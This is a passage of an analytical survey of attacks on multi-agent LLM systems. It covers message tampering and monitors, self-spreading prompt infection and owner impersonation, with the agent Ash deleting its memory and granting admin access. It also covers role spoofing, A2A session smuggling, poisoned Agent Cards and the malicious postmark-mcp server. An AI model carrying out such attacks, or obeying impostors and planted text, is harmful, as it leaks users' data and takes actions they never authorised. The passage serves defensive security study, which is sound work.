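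The attack succeeded in 71.8–95.3% of cases, depending on the task and architecture. An attempt counted as a success if the attacker's goal appeared in the system's final output. The attacker chose the goal to suit the task, and a wrong answer to a biology question could count as much as sabotaged code. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom gave the attack an advantage over older attacks with fixed goals, so the difference in success rates partly reflects easier goals.

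The paper also tests those older attacks on the same tasks, which makes it useful for comparing architectures. It includes two forms of Agent-in-the-Middle and a hostile member, which is an agent inside the system that argues for the wrong conclusion. The figures below are averages over the six sets of tasks.

| Attack | Flat | Chain | Hierarchy | Stealth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile member | 38.8% | 45.9% | 31.5% | 55.2 |
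| Agent-in-the-Middle, steering the output | 66.6% | 74.5% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, blocking the task | 69.3% | 73.1% | 65.9% | 21.0 |
| Gradual tampering | 80.3% | 83.0% | 85.3% | 73.9 |

Against the older attacks, the chain was the weakest architecture and the hierarchy the strongest. It makes sense that a chain would do badly, since its last agent writes the answer and relies on what the others pass along. But the gradual attack worked best against the hierarchy, so architecture can't be relied on for protection. Altering messages worked far better than joining the discussion as a hostile member, since the other agents can dispute a wrong claim but have no way to notice that an honest agent's message has been changed.

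The stealth score comes from a monitor, also running on Llama 3.1 70B, that checks whether each message suits the sender, is relevant to the task and contains anything malicious. The score is presumably the share of messages the monitor lets through. If so, the monitor would catch most Agent-in-the-Middle messages but only about a quarter of the gradual changes. Yan and colleagues report success and stealth separately, so their results don't show how many attacks would both work and go unnoticed. A monitor built on a stronger model might also do better, since Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024.

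Having the sender sign each message is a more reliable defence than reading messages for signs of tampering, because any change breaks the signature, however natural the new wording looks. Yan and colleagues note that messages between agents often lack this protection. They assume an attacker who already controls some of the links and can watch the system for a long time, which is a strong assumption for many present systems. AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run their agents on one machine and pass messages by ordinary function calls, so an interceptor would need access to that machine. The assumption is more plausible when agents belong to different companies, or when an orchestrator relays every message. Encrypting each link would not stop a compromised orchestrator from changing the messages it relays, but the original sender's signature would reveal the change.

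Signatures don't protect against a corrupted sender. Yan and colleagues tested a hostile member as a point of comparison. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark devoted to adversarial risks in multi-agent systems.

### Instructions that spread between agents

A corrupted agent can also corrupt others. In October 2024, Lee and Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* that an injected instruction could copy itself from one agent to the next, like a computer virus. An agent that reads the instruction includes it in its output, and the agents that read that output may do the same. Lee and Tiwari tried labelling messages to show which came from an agent, but this was not enough by itself. Lupinacci and colleagues summarise the risks as stolen data, fraud and disruption of the whole system, and note that more capable models carried out the attack more effectively. They add that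 the infection relied on material from outside the system as well as direct messages between agents.

The idea is now standard in the threat literature. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single doctored image, given to one agent that could process images, spread from agent to agent until it had affected more than a million of them. The survey also identifies the usual chain of command as a weakness, because subordinate agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently, and the orchestrator reads what the subordinates send back. An attacker who corrupts a minor agent can therefore send harmful instructions upwards or sideways through the system.

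The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the connection between agents, because the infected agent sends the harmful text itself, in the normal way and with a valid signature. The survey concludes that authenticating the channel is not a sufficient defence.

### How old the tested models are

The experiments above all used models released before 2026, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often these attacks would succeed against current models. The newest models in the peer-request tests, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from mid-2025. The agents whose messages Yan and colleagues altered ran on a model from 2024. Syed and Yasaei published in 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025.

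Some findings have held up across older models. Yan and colleagues' rerun of Agent-in-the-Middle is the closest here to a replication. On Llama, the attack succeeded 67–69% of the time on average, not far below the rates He and colleagues obtained with GPT models, though the tasks differed. Research on self-propagating attacks has also continued. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites *AgentWorm*, a study of such attacks that was revised in July 2026.

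Newer models may well refuse more of these requests, which would help with commands that look harmful, as in the peer test, but less with altered messages. However carefully its developer trained it, a purchasing agent that reads "forty sacks" in an altered message from the mill has no harmful-looking request to refuse.

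## Impersonating an agent's owner or a fellow agent

An attacker who can't alter a trusted party's messages may still be able to send new ones in its name. In February 2026, a researcher messaged an AI agent called Ash while posing as its owner, Chris. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) includes the attack among eleven case studies from a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave.

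The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat channels, memory and tools. Ash used the model Kimi K2.5 and talked to people on Discord, a chat platform. It could run commands on its own virtual machine and edit the files that held its instructions and memory.

### A false owner in a new channel

The researcher first asked Ash for sensitive information about other users without impersonating anyone. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes. Ash noticed that the ID was not Chris's and refused again.

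Still using the name "Chris", the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash. This time Ash accepted the false identity and complied with the researcher's requests to shut down, delete its memory and settings files, and give someone else administrative access. The researcher also renamed it "Amber". The project's *Memory Dashboard* (2026) shows that the new name was still in Ash's memory file at the end of the attack session, and that Ash got its old name back only in a separate recovery session.

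In the new channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation, which contained its suspicions and the IDs it had compared. The attacker's ID had not changed, but Ash had no lasting record of Chris's ID to check it against, and went by the display name and the tone of the messages. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's permanent instructions. They add that this gets harder when an agent works across several platforms, which may not offer a stable ID.

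The case shows that the attack can work but not how often it succeeds. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one found this route, and the team did not document every failed attempt. The method worked at least once more, after the two weeks were over, when another researcher posed as Chris, reported a fabricated emergency and told Ash to spread the news. Ash emailed the defamatory story to its whole mailing list.

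A researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen. An impostor in control of that account would also have confirmed that all was well. Each agent then took the other's agreement as reassurance, though both relied on the same account. They were right to reject the email, but they would also have turned away a real owner who had lost the account this way. Their refusal may be partly due to the model they ran on, Claude Opus 4.6, as well as to the less convincing approach.

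### The same mistake in ordinary software

OpenClaw's documentation warns that the framework is meant for one trusted operator and is not a security barrier between hostile users who share an agent. Shapira and colleagues therefore used it in a way its makers advise against. But OpenClaw also had a similar flaw in a feature meant to keep strangers out.

Operators can give OpenClaw a list of people who may command the agent. Versions before 2026.5.7 matched Discord users to this list by display name instead of ID, according to *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms*, by the security research firm IANS (2026), reports that the maintainers had already fixed the problem for Telegram, but it remained in the connections to Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams. Security engineer Philip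 Garabandic found these remaining flaws with an AI tool that studied OpenClaw's earlier vulnerabilities. The maintainers have since switched to matching by ID. The practical impact of the Slack flaw depends on how the operator has set up the system, according to *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), a notice in the GitHub Advisory Database.

This flaw was easier to fix than Ash's mistake, because once ordinary code compares IDs, a stranger can't get past it by sounding like the owner. But the list only controls who can reach the agent. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for whether agents act only on properly authorized requests, audited four systems related to OpenClaw and found that all four used the sender's identity only to decide whether to let a message in. After that, the model received every instruction as plain text and couldn't reliably tell the user's request from one in a document it had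 read.

Ash saw Discord IDs but had to infer what they meant. The software did not restrict shutdowns or deletions to Chris's account. According to OpenClaw's *Trust model*, session keys, which label conversations, determine where the software sends messages but do not authorize anything.

### When a tool's output passes for the user

Ash's impostor needed access to a chat channel, but in role spoofing an attacker only needs to place text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The text imitates a message from the user, and the model acts on it as if the user had sent it.

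Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested this in two ways. The first test used 24 simple tasks that Claude Opus 5 wrote, involving email, calendars, documents, bank accounts and climate control. The user asked for one task, which required the agent to look something up with a tool, and the tool's output contained a disguised request for another of the 24. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted task.

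The second test used AgentDojo, an established prompt injection benchmark that includes some openly malicious tasks. Models refuse some of these even when the user asks, so the researchers also measured how often each model carried out the same tasks for a real user.

| Model | Simple tasks, planted | AgentDojo, user asked | AgentDojo, planted | AgentDojo, planted as share of user rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
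| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.5% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not reported | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |

On the simple tasks, the agents took tool output for the user's own request more than 95% of the time with five of the six models. The AgentDojo rates look much lower, but for several models this is mostly because they would have refused the user too. Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the planted tasks, and was no more willing when a real user asked. (The difference between its two rates is within the margin of error.)

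The AgentDojo test gave the attacker more freedom than the benchmark normally allows. With the benchmark's default formatting of tool output, the attack worked on GPT-5.4, at 86.6% of the rate for real users, but failed on Opus 5. With another common format, it worked on both models, at about 83% of the rate for real users. Formatting can therefore block one version of the attack without fixing the confusion it exploits.

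A model could also recognise that a request came from a tool and follow it anyway. To test this, the researchers asked two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, who had sent various passages. The models misattributed part of a tool's output only when it contained an attack that had fooled them. This is good evidence that these two models were confused about who sent the request, and it makes confusion the most likely explanation for the other models.

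### How models keep track of the speaker

The software around a model puts a special marker at the start of each message and names the sender just after it. Outside text can't contain a genuine marker, so a model could always identify the sender by looking back to the most recent marker. Edelman and colleagues prove that even a two-layer network can follow this rule.

Models also rely on two kinds of cue that an attacker can imitate. One is content, such as a short request that sounds like a user or a block of data that looks like tool output. The other is structure, meaning anything that resembles the start of a new message, even if the marker is fake. In ordinary training conversations, following these cues nearly always produces the same result as following the correct rule, so a model can do well in training without learning the rule.

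The researchers separated the cues by showing models conversations in which only the content or only the structure was misleading. Misleading structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 was more susceptible to misleading content. How much each cue matters is uncertain because the results changed with the wording of the question. Still, the results complicate Ye and colleagues' claim that models judge a text's source by how it sounds, since structure can matter too. An attack that imitates both content and structure works on models with either weakness.

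This also helps explain why training against prompt injection can leave a model open to role spoofing. Before this training, Qwen3.5-27B named the wrong sender in every test with misleading content or structure. After training on misleading content, it named the right sender in all new cases of that kind, but in at most 36.2% of cases with misleading structure. After training on misleading structure instead, it was right in every case with misleading structure and in none with misleading content. Training against misleading content also made a much smaller network built for the study rely more on structure, including fake structure.

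### Detecting the confusion

The software that runs a model always has a record of which text came from a tool. The proposed defence compares that record with how the model treats the text internally. Ye and colleagues had already found that the degree of confusion inside a model, measured before it wrote anything, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

Edelman and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model treats each piece of text as tool output. The probe raises an alarm if the model seems to treat part of a tool's output as coming from someone else. The training conversations were made up of random text fragments and included no attacks.

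On Gemma and Qwen, the probes could catch more than 99% of the attacks with no false alarms on about 2,150 clean test cases. The researchers left out attacks that had failed to fool the model in eight attempts. The probes outperformed classifiers trained on actual attacks. Asking the model who had sent a passage worked perfectly until the planted text included an instruction to give the wrong answer. That method then caught almost none of the attacks on Gemma and a quarter of those on Qwen, while the probes still caught all of them.

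The role probe checks for a mismatch between the actual and the perceived sender rather than for harmful text, so it may handle unfamiliar attacks better than Syed and Yasaei's classifiers did.

The probe needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't add one itself. Edelman and colleagues tested it only on the two open models, and not against attackers who design their text to evade it. It also can't detect an injection that succeeds without posing as another speaker. It wouldn't have protected Ash either, because the impostor's messages did come from a person in a chat channel, and a probe that can detect a tool posing as the user can't detect that the user is the wrong person.

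### Believing a claim and granting access

A model can believe an impostor's false identity without giving the impostor any new access. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, call this mistaken belief "conversational false authentication". They told each of five models that the user was one of its developers, and all five replied that they could not verify the claim. Abbas and Xu then asked each model to devise a test of it.

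Claude declined because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that good answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 each wrote a test, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, even though the answers drew on public documentation and general engineering knowledge. Harder questions would not have solved the problem, because an impostor can get the answers from a leak, a colleague or another model. The paper reports one outcome per model, so it doesn't show how often any of them would make this mistake.

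The accepted identity gave the user no additional access. Qwen and Mistral replied that the user had gained no new permissions, and Llama kept refusing requests for passwords, keys and server details. Llama did output supposedly hidden details of its own set-up, but some did not match the computer it was running on, so they were probably invented. This is only modest evidence that accepting an identity does not lead a model to grant more access, because Qwen and Mistral were describing their own behaviour and an ordinary chat service has few privileged tools to unlock.

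Ash's false belief was enough to cause harm because the agent could already delete its files and the software did not check who was asking. Abbas and Xu warn that if an application saves the model's verdict in memory, a later session may treat "verified developer" as an established fact, though they did not observe this. They recommend that only an outside authentication system be able to change a user's recorded identity, whatever the model concludes from a conversation.

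### A place in the workflow as proof of identity

Agents can also misidentify each other. Hossain and colleagues note that agents often identify their peers from the conversation and from descriptions of each agent's role, both of which an attacker can imitate. In an automated pipeline, where each agent passes its work to the next, the software may not check even these, and may treat whatever responds to a request at a given step as the agent that belongs there.

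In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) searched 147 traces, which are step-by-step records of agents at work, for weaknesses that would allow impersonation. The traces came from an existing collection based on the GAIA and SWE-Bench Lite benchmarks, and none of the agents were under attack. When a call failed, the software often retried it without checking that the same party was answering. An attacker who replaced the original agent or tool between attempts would be trusted in its place.

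The researchers found the pattern in 77 traces, or 52.4%. This figure measures exposure, not successful attacks. It is also weak evidence of how easily an attacker could get into position, since a retry within one well-protected computer may be quite safe.

The figure may not be good evidence about impersonating fellow agents either. The pattern appeared in 83.9% of the SWE-Bench traces and 44.0% of the GAIA traces, but the SWE-Bench system had only one agent, so the unchecked party there must usually have been a tool. Unverified retries are still a weakness in that case, but the attacker would be replacing a tool rather than a fellow agent.

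In a separate simulation, Bappy and colleagues placed false agents in a pipeline of ten. An attack counted as successful if later agents accepted the harmful output and passed it on, which happened in 76–78% of runs with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The pipeline seldom corrected itself afterwards, and the highest recovery rate was 22%, with Claude. The researchers put the false agents in place themselves, so these figures show what happens after a substitution, not how likely an attacker is to achieve one.

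The similar rates across models support the paper's view that the pipeline's design matters more than the choice of model. But its formal argument that the model has no effect at all is circular, because it defines success as the failure of a check between agents and leaves the model out of the formula. In the simulation, Claude consistently kept more of its accuracy under attack than the other two models.

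Bappy and colleagues recommend giving each agent a cryptographic credential and checking it with every message between agents. This would stop a stranger from impersonating an agent by answering in its place, however convincing the answer.

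## Hostile agents in Agent2Agent sessions

Checking credentials doesn't help when the mill's own agent is hostile. In A2A, such an agent can influence its client through the Agent Card, which the client reads before they talk, and through the conversation itself.

### An ordinary exchange

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) divides an A2A exchange into six stages. In the first, the bakeries' purchasing agent fetches the mill's Agent Card, typically from a standard address on the mill's website. It then logs in by a method the card lists and sends a message asking for forty sacks of flour. The mill's agent either answers at once or opens a task, which has its own ID and status. While it works, it sends updates and may pause to ask for more information, such as which bakery needs the flour first, continuing once the purchasing agent replies. The protocol sets no limit on how often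 it can pause to ask. Finally, the task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

Any output, such as a delivery schedule, comes back as an "artifact". *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) notes that other agents may use artifacts or pass them on. The conversation's context ID lets the mill's agent consider earlier orders. The pauses give a remote agent a legitimate reason to question its client, and a hostile agent can misuse this.

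### Session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls "agent session smuggling". A user talked to a financial assistant that could look up the user's portfolio and buy and sell shares. The assistant got market news from a hostile remote research assistant. According to *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese edition of Unit 42's report, the team adapted both agents from examples in Google's Agent Development Kit and connected them through A2A. The financial assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the research assistant on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

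In the first demonstration, the user asked for a briefing on the AI market. Before answering, the research assistant asked the financial assistant a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions. The financial assistant gradually gave away its instructions, the details of its tools and the user's earlier conversation. Its log has 17 entries between the request for news and the final answer.

In the second attack, the research assistant added requirements of its own to the news request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, either from public information or from an attack like the first.

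In both cases, the research assistant also delivered the news. The developer interface used in the tests showed every intermediate step, but Unit 42 expects users of an ordinary chat product would see only the final summary.

The demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often it succeeds, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many attempts it made. Unit 42 had not seen real attackers use the technique.

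They also do not show how much the session contributed. Unit 42 argues that a hostile agent can build false trust over several exchanges and adapt to the replies. This is plausible, since Buyl and colleagues found that a friendly chat made models easier to persuade. But Unit 42 did not compare the attack with one that made the same requests in a single message. The research assistant also had no record of honest work, so the financial assistant trusted it only because it was part of the set-up. Unit 42 cites the first version of the paper by Lupinacci and colleagues as evidence that agents trust their collaborators by default, but the tests in that paper differed in too many ways to establish this.

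Unit 42 proposes four safeguards but reports no tests of them:

- **Confirmation outside the conversation.** The software pauses before any sensitive action and asks the user through a channel the model can't influence, such as a push notification. This would probably have stopped the share purchase. It would have done less about the leak, because few developers would class answering a colleague's question as a sensitive action.
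- **Context grounding.** The client records what the user originally wanted and ends the session if the remote agent strays too far from it. Buying shares is a long way from summarising the news, but a patient attacker's questions may stay close to the subject.
- **Verified identity.** Agents present credentials such as signed Agent Cards before they start. Unit 42 acknowledges that this doesn't help if an attacker has subverted a trusted agent.
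- **Visible activity.** The interface shows the user which tools the client is using and when a remote agent is giving it instructions. The user still has to be watching.

### Misplaced trust and gaps in the protocol

Unit 42 states that it found no vulnerability in A2A itself, and its demonstrations support this. The financial assistant's owner had connected it to the research assistant, which then sent the kind of messages A2A allows. The fault was in letting those messages trigger a share purchase, which the financial assistant made with its own tool. A2A does not govern how a client uses its tools.

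However, A2A has gaps of its own. Lotfi and colleagues looked for attacks that remain possible when every participant follows all the rules and uses every optional safeguard. They used language models to turn version 1.0.0 of the specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched the model for weaknesses. Expert reviewers confirmed 11 of the 16 candidate weaknesses, rejected four and found one duplicate.

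One confirmed gap is that a context, unlike a task, doesn't belong to the client that created it. If another of the mill's customers learns the context ID of the bakeries' conversation, the specification allows that customer to open a new task in it, and the mill's agent may then answer using what the bakeries have told it. The intruder's messages also become part of the history that the mill's agent consults for the bakeries' next order. The intruder exploits an established relationship without impersonating either side. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server tie each context to its creator and refuse anyone the creator hasn't authorized.

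Another gap appears when agents pass work along a chain. Each agent can identify only the one that contacted it directly. If the last agent asks for a password or other credential, the request passes back along the chain to the user, who sees it coming from the familiar first agent. The user can't tell which agent requested the credential, and a hostile agent in the middle could keep it and reuse it.

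These findings come from the text of the specification, not from attacks on working systems, and a careful developer could add the missing checks. The researchers built separate machine-checked models for three of the gaps, including these two. In each model, the attack was possible under the existing rules and the proposed fix prevented it. A2A's maintainers are working with the researchers on these two gaps. Closing them would not stop session smuggling, which did not depend on either one.

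### Agent Cards that attract tasks or carry instructions

A remote agent can influence its client before they exchange any messages, through the description in its Agent Card. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, this description helps users and other agents understand the agent's purpose. The client's model may read it when deciding which agent gets a task.

*Agent In the Middle*, a post from LevelBlue's SpiderLabs security team, shows how a rogue agent can use a dishonest description to get chosen for a task. A consultant set up four dummy agents on one computer: one repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies, and the rogue claimed to be good at everything. The rogue's card also included an instruction to choose it every time. When asked for the value of a pound in dollars, the host's model identified the currency agent as the best fit but picked the rogue.

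The post describes a test that put one question to one unnamed model. Because the card combined a boast with an instruction, the test can't separate their effects. It was meant to show how an attacker who has taken over one minor agent could attract tasks meant for other agents, along with the data that users send with them. The consultant writes that this isn't necessarily A2A's fault.

In March 2026, *Agent Card Poisoning*, from the network testing equipment maker Keysight, demonstrated a more direct attack. A host agent was handling a hotel booking that included the guest's name and payment card details. When planning the job, it copied the previously collected agent cards of all known remote agents word for word into its model's context. Hidden instructions in one card caused the model to send the whole booking to an outside address before passing the job to the hotel agent as usual.

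The host in this demonstration refreshes its stored cards periodically, without waiting for a user's request. A familiar agent's card could therefore change between jobs, and the new text would reach the model. Unit 42 lists such a change among the threats to A2A but did not demonstrate it.

Keysight names no model and gives no success rate, and the post also promotes a product that simulates the attack. The attack's success probably depends heavily on where the software puts the Agent Card's text. Cohen, in *One Agent to Rule Them All*, warns about adding it to the delegating agent's instructions. Syed and Yasaei found that models obeyed harmful text far more often in a tool's description than in its output. An Agent Card resembles a tool description, but no one appears to have repeated their comparison using cards.

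### Independent measurements

An Agent Card can attract requests through flattering wording alone, without containing any instruction. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave 106 flight-booking requests and a list of Agent Cards to GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. The list included the genuine ticketing agent's card and a copy with altered wording. When one description was positive and the other negative, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time. When the two were similar in tone, they chose the slightly more positive one 84% of the time. A card that repeated the same description three times was chosen about 90% of the time.

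These percentages exaggerate how much wording matters in practice. The two ticketing agents offered the same service, so the models had little else to go on, and avoiding an agent with a negative description is reasonable. Qiao and colleagues also gave the models no history with either agent, so their experiment doesn't show whether a well-written card could draw a purchasing agent away from a mill that had served it well for seven months.

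*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on the A2A project's official demonstrations for travel, healthcare and finance. Several succeeded every time. Two of the six involve Agent Cards. In card spoofing, the client must pick the genuine card from a set that also contains ten altered copies. In capability cloaking, an agent with an honest-looking card has hidden functions, and the benchmark measures how much this degrades the system's work.

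The spoofing test counts any choice except the genuine card as a success for the attacker, so a model that chose at random would be fooled about 91% of the time. A high rate would show that the model can't identify the right card, not that the false ones were persuasive. Successful attacks on the project's *a2a samples* are also weak evidence about systems with proper safeguards, because the documentation warns that the sample code only illustrates how the protocol works.

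Hostile Agent Cards seem to be rare on the public internet so far. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people reviewed every card and agreed that 282 were benign, 27 were suspicious and one was malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency service, whose marketing text included a line directing readers to recommend it above its competitors. The reviewers judged only the text, so an agent with a benign card could still behave badly. The search also missed any cards companies keep on private networks.

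The researchers then tested whether language models could screen cards before a client uses them. They tried nine models on the 310 live cards, and on 60 benign cards from that collection together with 600 manipulated versions. A malicious card among the 600 counted as caught only if the model called it malicious, not merely suspicious. Results for five of the models were:

| Model | Suspicious or malicious live cards caught | Benign live cards wrongly flagged | Manipulated cards caught | Benign originals wrongly flagged |
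|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline result is GPT-5.5's 97.0% detection rate with 1.7% false alarms. The live cards are a better guide to everyday use, and GPT-5.5 flagged 39 of those, 14 of them benign. Most models had far higher false alarm rates on the full set of benign cards than on the 60 originals, although the researchers had picked those 60 at random from the same set. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was five times as high, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

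Open instructions were easier to catch than exaggerated claims. Opus 4.8 detected every manipulated card with an open instruction, but only 75% of those with exaggerated claims meant to win tasks. Ordinary advertising also exaggerates, which makes this kind of manipulation harder to identify. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured only detection, not whether the missed cards would have changed a client's behaviour.

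### Rules for untrusted text

The latest release listed in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is version 1.0.0. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, it has no binding guidance on whether to trust an agent's card, beyond checking the card's format. Lotfi and colleagues found that the specification only recommends many important protections or makes them optional. It also has no way to verify the skills an agent advertises, even when the card is signed.

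The clearest warning is in the documentation for the sample code, which tells developers to treat any agent outside their control as potentially untrusted and to handle its card, messages, artifacts and task statuses as untrusted input. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation gives the same advice about cards. Following the documentation's advice would better protect developers against both poisoned cards and session smuggling, but A2A does not require it.

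The sample documentation's advice to clean card data before it goes into a prompt is also hard to carry out. Software can remove hidden characters and cut overlong descriptions, but it can't reliably remove a false claim written in ordinary language. The client has to read the description to choose an agent, so the description will unavoidably have some influence on the client.

### Amazon Bedrock's built-in protections

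Companies can also run a team of agents on one managed service. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* tested such a team on Amazon Bedrock, where a supervisor agent divides work among specialist agents. In one of Bedrock's two modes for this, a router sends simple requests straight to a specialist. The test system was Amazon's training example, an energy management application with a supervisor and three specialists, all running on the model Amazon Nova Premier.

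The attacker was an ordinary user of the application's chatbot, and all the agents were genuine. Through the chat, Unit 42 worked out which mode the system was using and what each specialist did, then got the supervisor or router to pass Unit 42's text to a chosen specialist. One specialist paraphrased its instructions, and another revealed the details of its tools. The solar panel specialist filed a fraudulent support ticket for a refund and free credits. In that case, the specialist received the harmful request from its own supervisor, so checking the sender's identity would not have helped.

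Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock, and it ran the attacks with two of the service's protections off. One is a pre-processing prompt, which checks and classifies a user's request before the agents see it. The other is a Guardrail, a filter that works independently of the agents' instructions and can detect prompt attacks. Unit 42 and Amazon's security team confirmed that both protections block these attacks when properly configured. Unit 42 reports no success rates and no attempts to get past the protections once they were on, so the result applies only to the attacks it had already written.

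This is still better evidence for a defence than Unit 42 offered on session smuggling, since it tested no defences against that attack. But the attack on Bedrock was easier to catch, because the hostile text arrived in a user's message, which the software could inspect before any agent acted. In the A2A demonstrations, the user's request was innocent and the attack came later, in a remote agent's replies. A filter would have to check those replies as well, and recognise an attack made up of questions that each look harmless.

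## Tools that turned harmful after being approved

A person usually approves a tool once, after reading its description or trying it briefly, and the agent keeps using it. The tool can change after that approval. In September 2025, an imitation of a real email connector went through fifteen clean versions before its developer released one that copied every outgoing message to an outside address.

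### The false Postmark connector

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. In 2025 it had an experimental MCP server that let AI assistants send email, with the code on GitHub. It had not published the server on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. A developer with no connection to the company copied the code and published it there as "postmark-mcp". The early versions worked like the original, but version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address.

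The security company Koi disclosed the attack on 25 September 2025 and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. The attack combined impersonation with betrayal, since the package carried Postmark's name and had worked harmlessly before it became malicious.

How much trust the honest versions could have earned depends on how long they were available, which was a few days at most according to the release dates. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. The Hacker News dates the first harmful version to 17 September. ReversingLabs' package database entry *postmark-mcp v1.0.9*, in a copy from 29 September, lists that version as fourteen days old, which agrees with Snyk's dates. Koi writes of tools that stay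 legitimate for months and of assistants that leak mail for months, which gives the mistaken impression that postmark-mcp did so.

The package was therefore clean for about two days. It then stayed on npm in its harmful form for about eight, until the developer deleted it. (Koi counts fifteen clean versions, but the numbers 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 would make sixteen, so the developer may have skipped one.)

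Nobody had more than two days' good experience of this tool, even though it had gone through fifteen versions. Anyone who first installed the latest version between 17 and 25 September had none. Most users probably relied on Postmark's name, or on the developer, who according to Koi used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Koi wonders whether the developer ran short of money or received a tempting offer, but the two-day gap makes it more likely that the developer had planned the theft from the start. The developer did not answer Koi's questions.

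### How many people it affected

The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, the only recorded figure. npm counts repeat downloads and downloads by automated scanners and mirrors, so this is not a count of users.

Koi calls its estimate of the harm a "guestimate". The company starts from 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that 20% are in active use, and counts each of those as a separate organisation, which gives 300 organisations. It then assumes that each organisation sends 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day.

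The real number may have been much lower. Dave Ferguson of the software security company ReversingLabs pointed out that the genuine project on GitHub had only one watcher and two stars, and suggested that the attack may have been a test. None of these accounts identifies an organisation whose mail was stolen. The theft could still have been serious for anyone who used the package, since business email contains invoices and password resets. Deleting the package from npm did not stop copies already installed, which kept forwarding mail until their owners removed them.

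### Why the agent could not notice

When a user asked the model to send an email, the model called the tool with a recipient, a subject and some text. The tool's code then added an outside address as an extra recipient, sent the message and reported success. The model never saw that address and followed no hostile instruction, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. MCP's login rules would not have helped either, because the tool was using access its user had given it.

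Herkos, a small project that makes a security checkpoint for MCP, acknowledges its product's limits in this case in *The malicious server*. Only an ordinary request to send an email would have passed through a checkpoint between the agent and the tool. Cutting the tool off from the internet would have stopped it from working. Herkos suggests that a list of permitted internet destinations could block this kind of attack, but that seems doubtful here, because the tool had to contact Postmark anyway and Postmark's own service delivered the extra copy.

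Two simpler checks would have helped more. Postmark's documentation did not list the package, so anyone who looked there before installing it had a reason to stop. Afterwards, the outside address appeared in users' email logs, which Snyk advised them to search. Postmark has since turned its experiment into an official npm package under the name of its parent company, ActiveCampaign. Only the holder of that name can publish npm packages under it, which makes the genuine connector easier to recognise.

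### Descriptions that change after approval

The developer of postmark-mcp changed the tool's code. A server can also change a tool's description, and software often accepts the new text without asking the user again. The security company Invariant Labs warned of this, calling it a "rug pull", in *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025, more than five months before the Postmark case.

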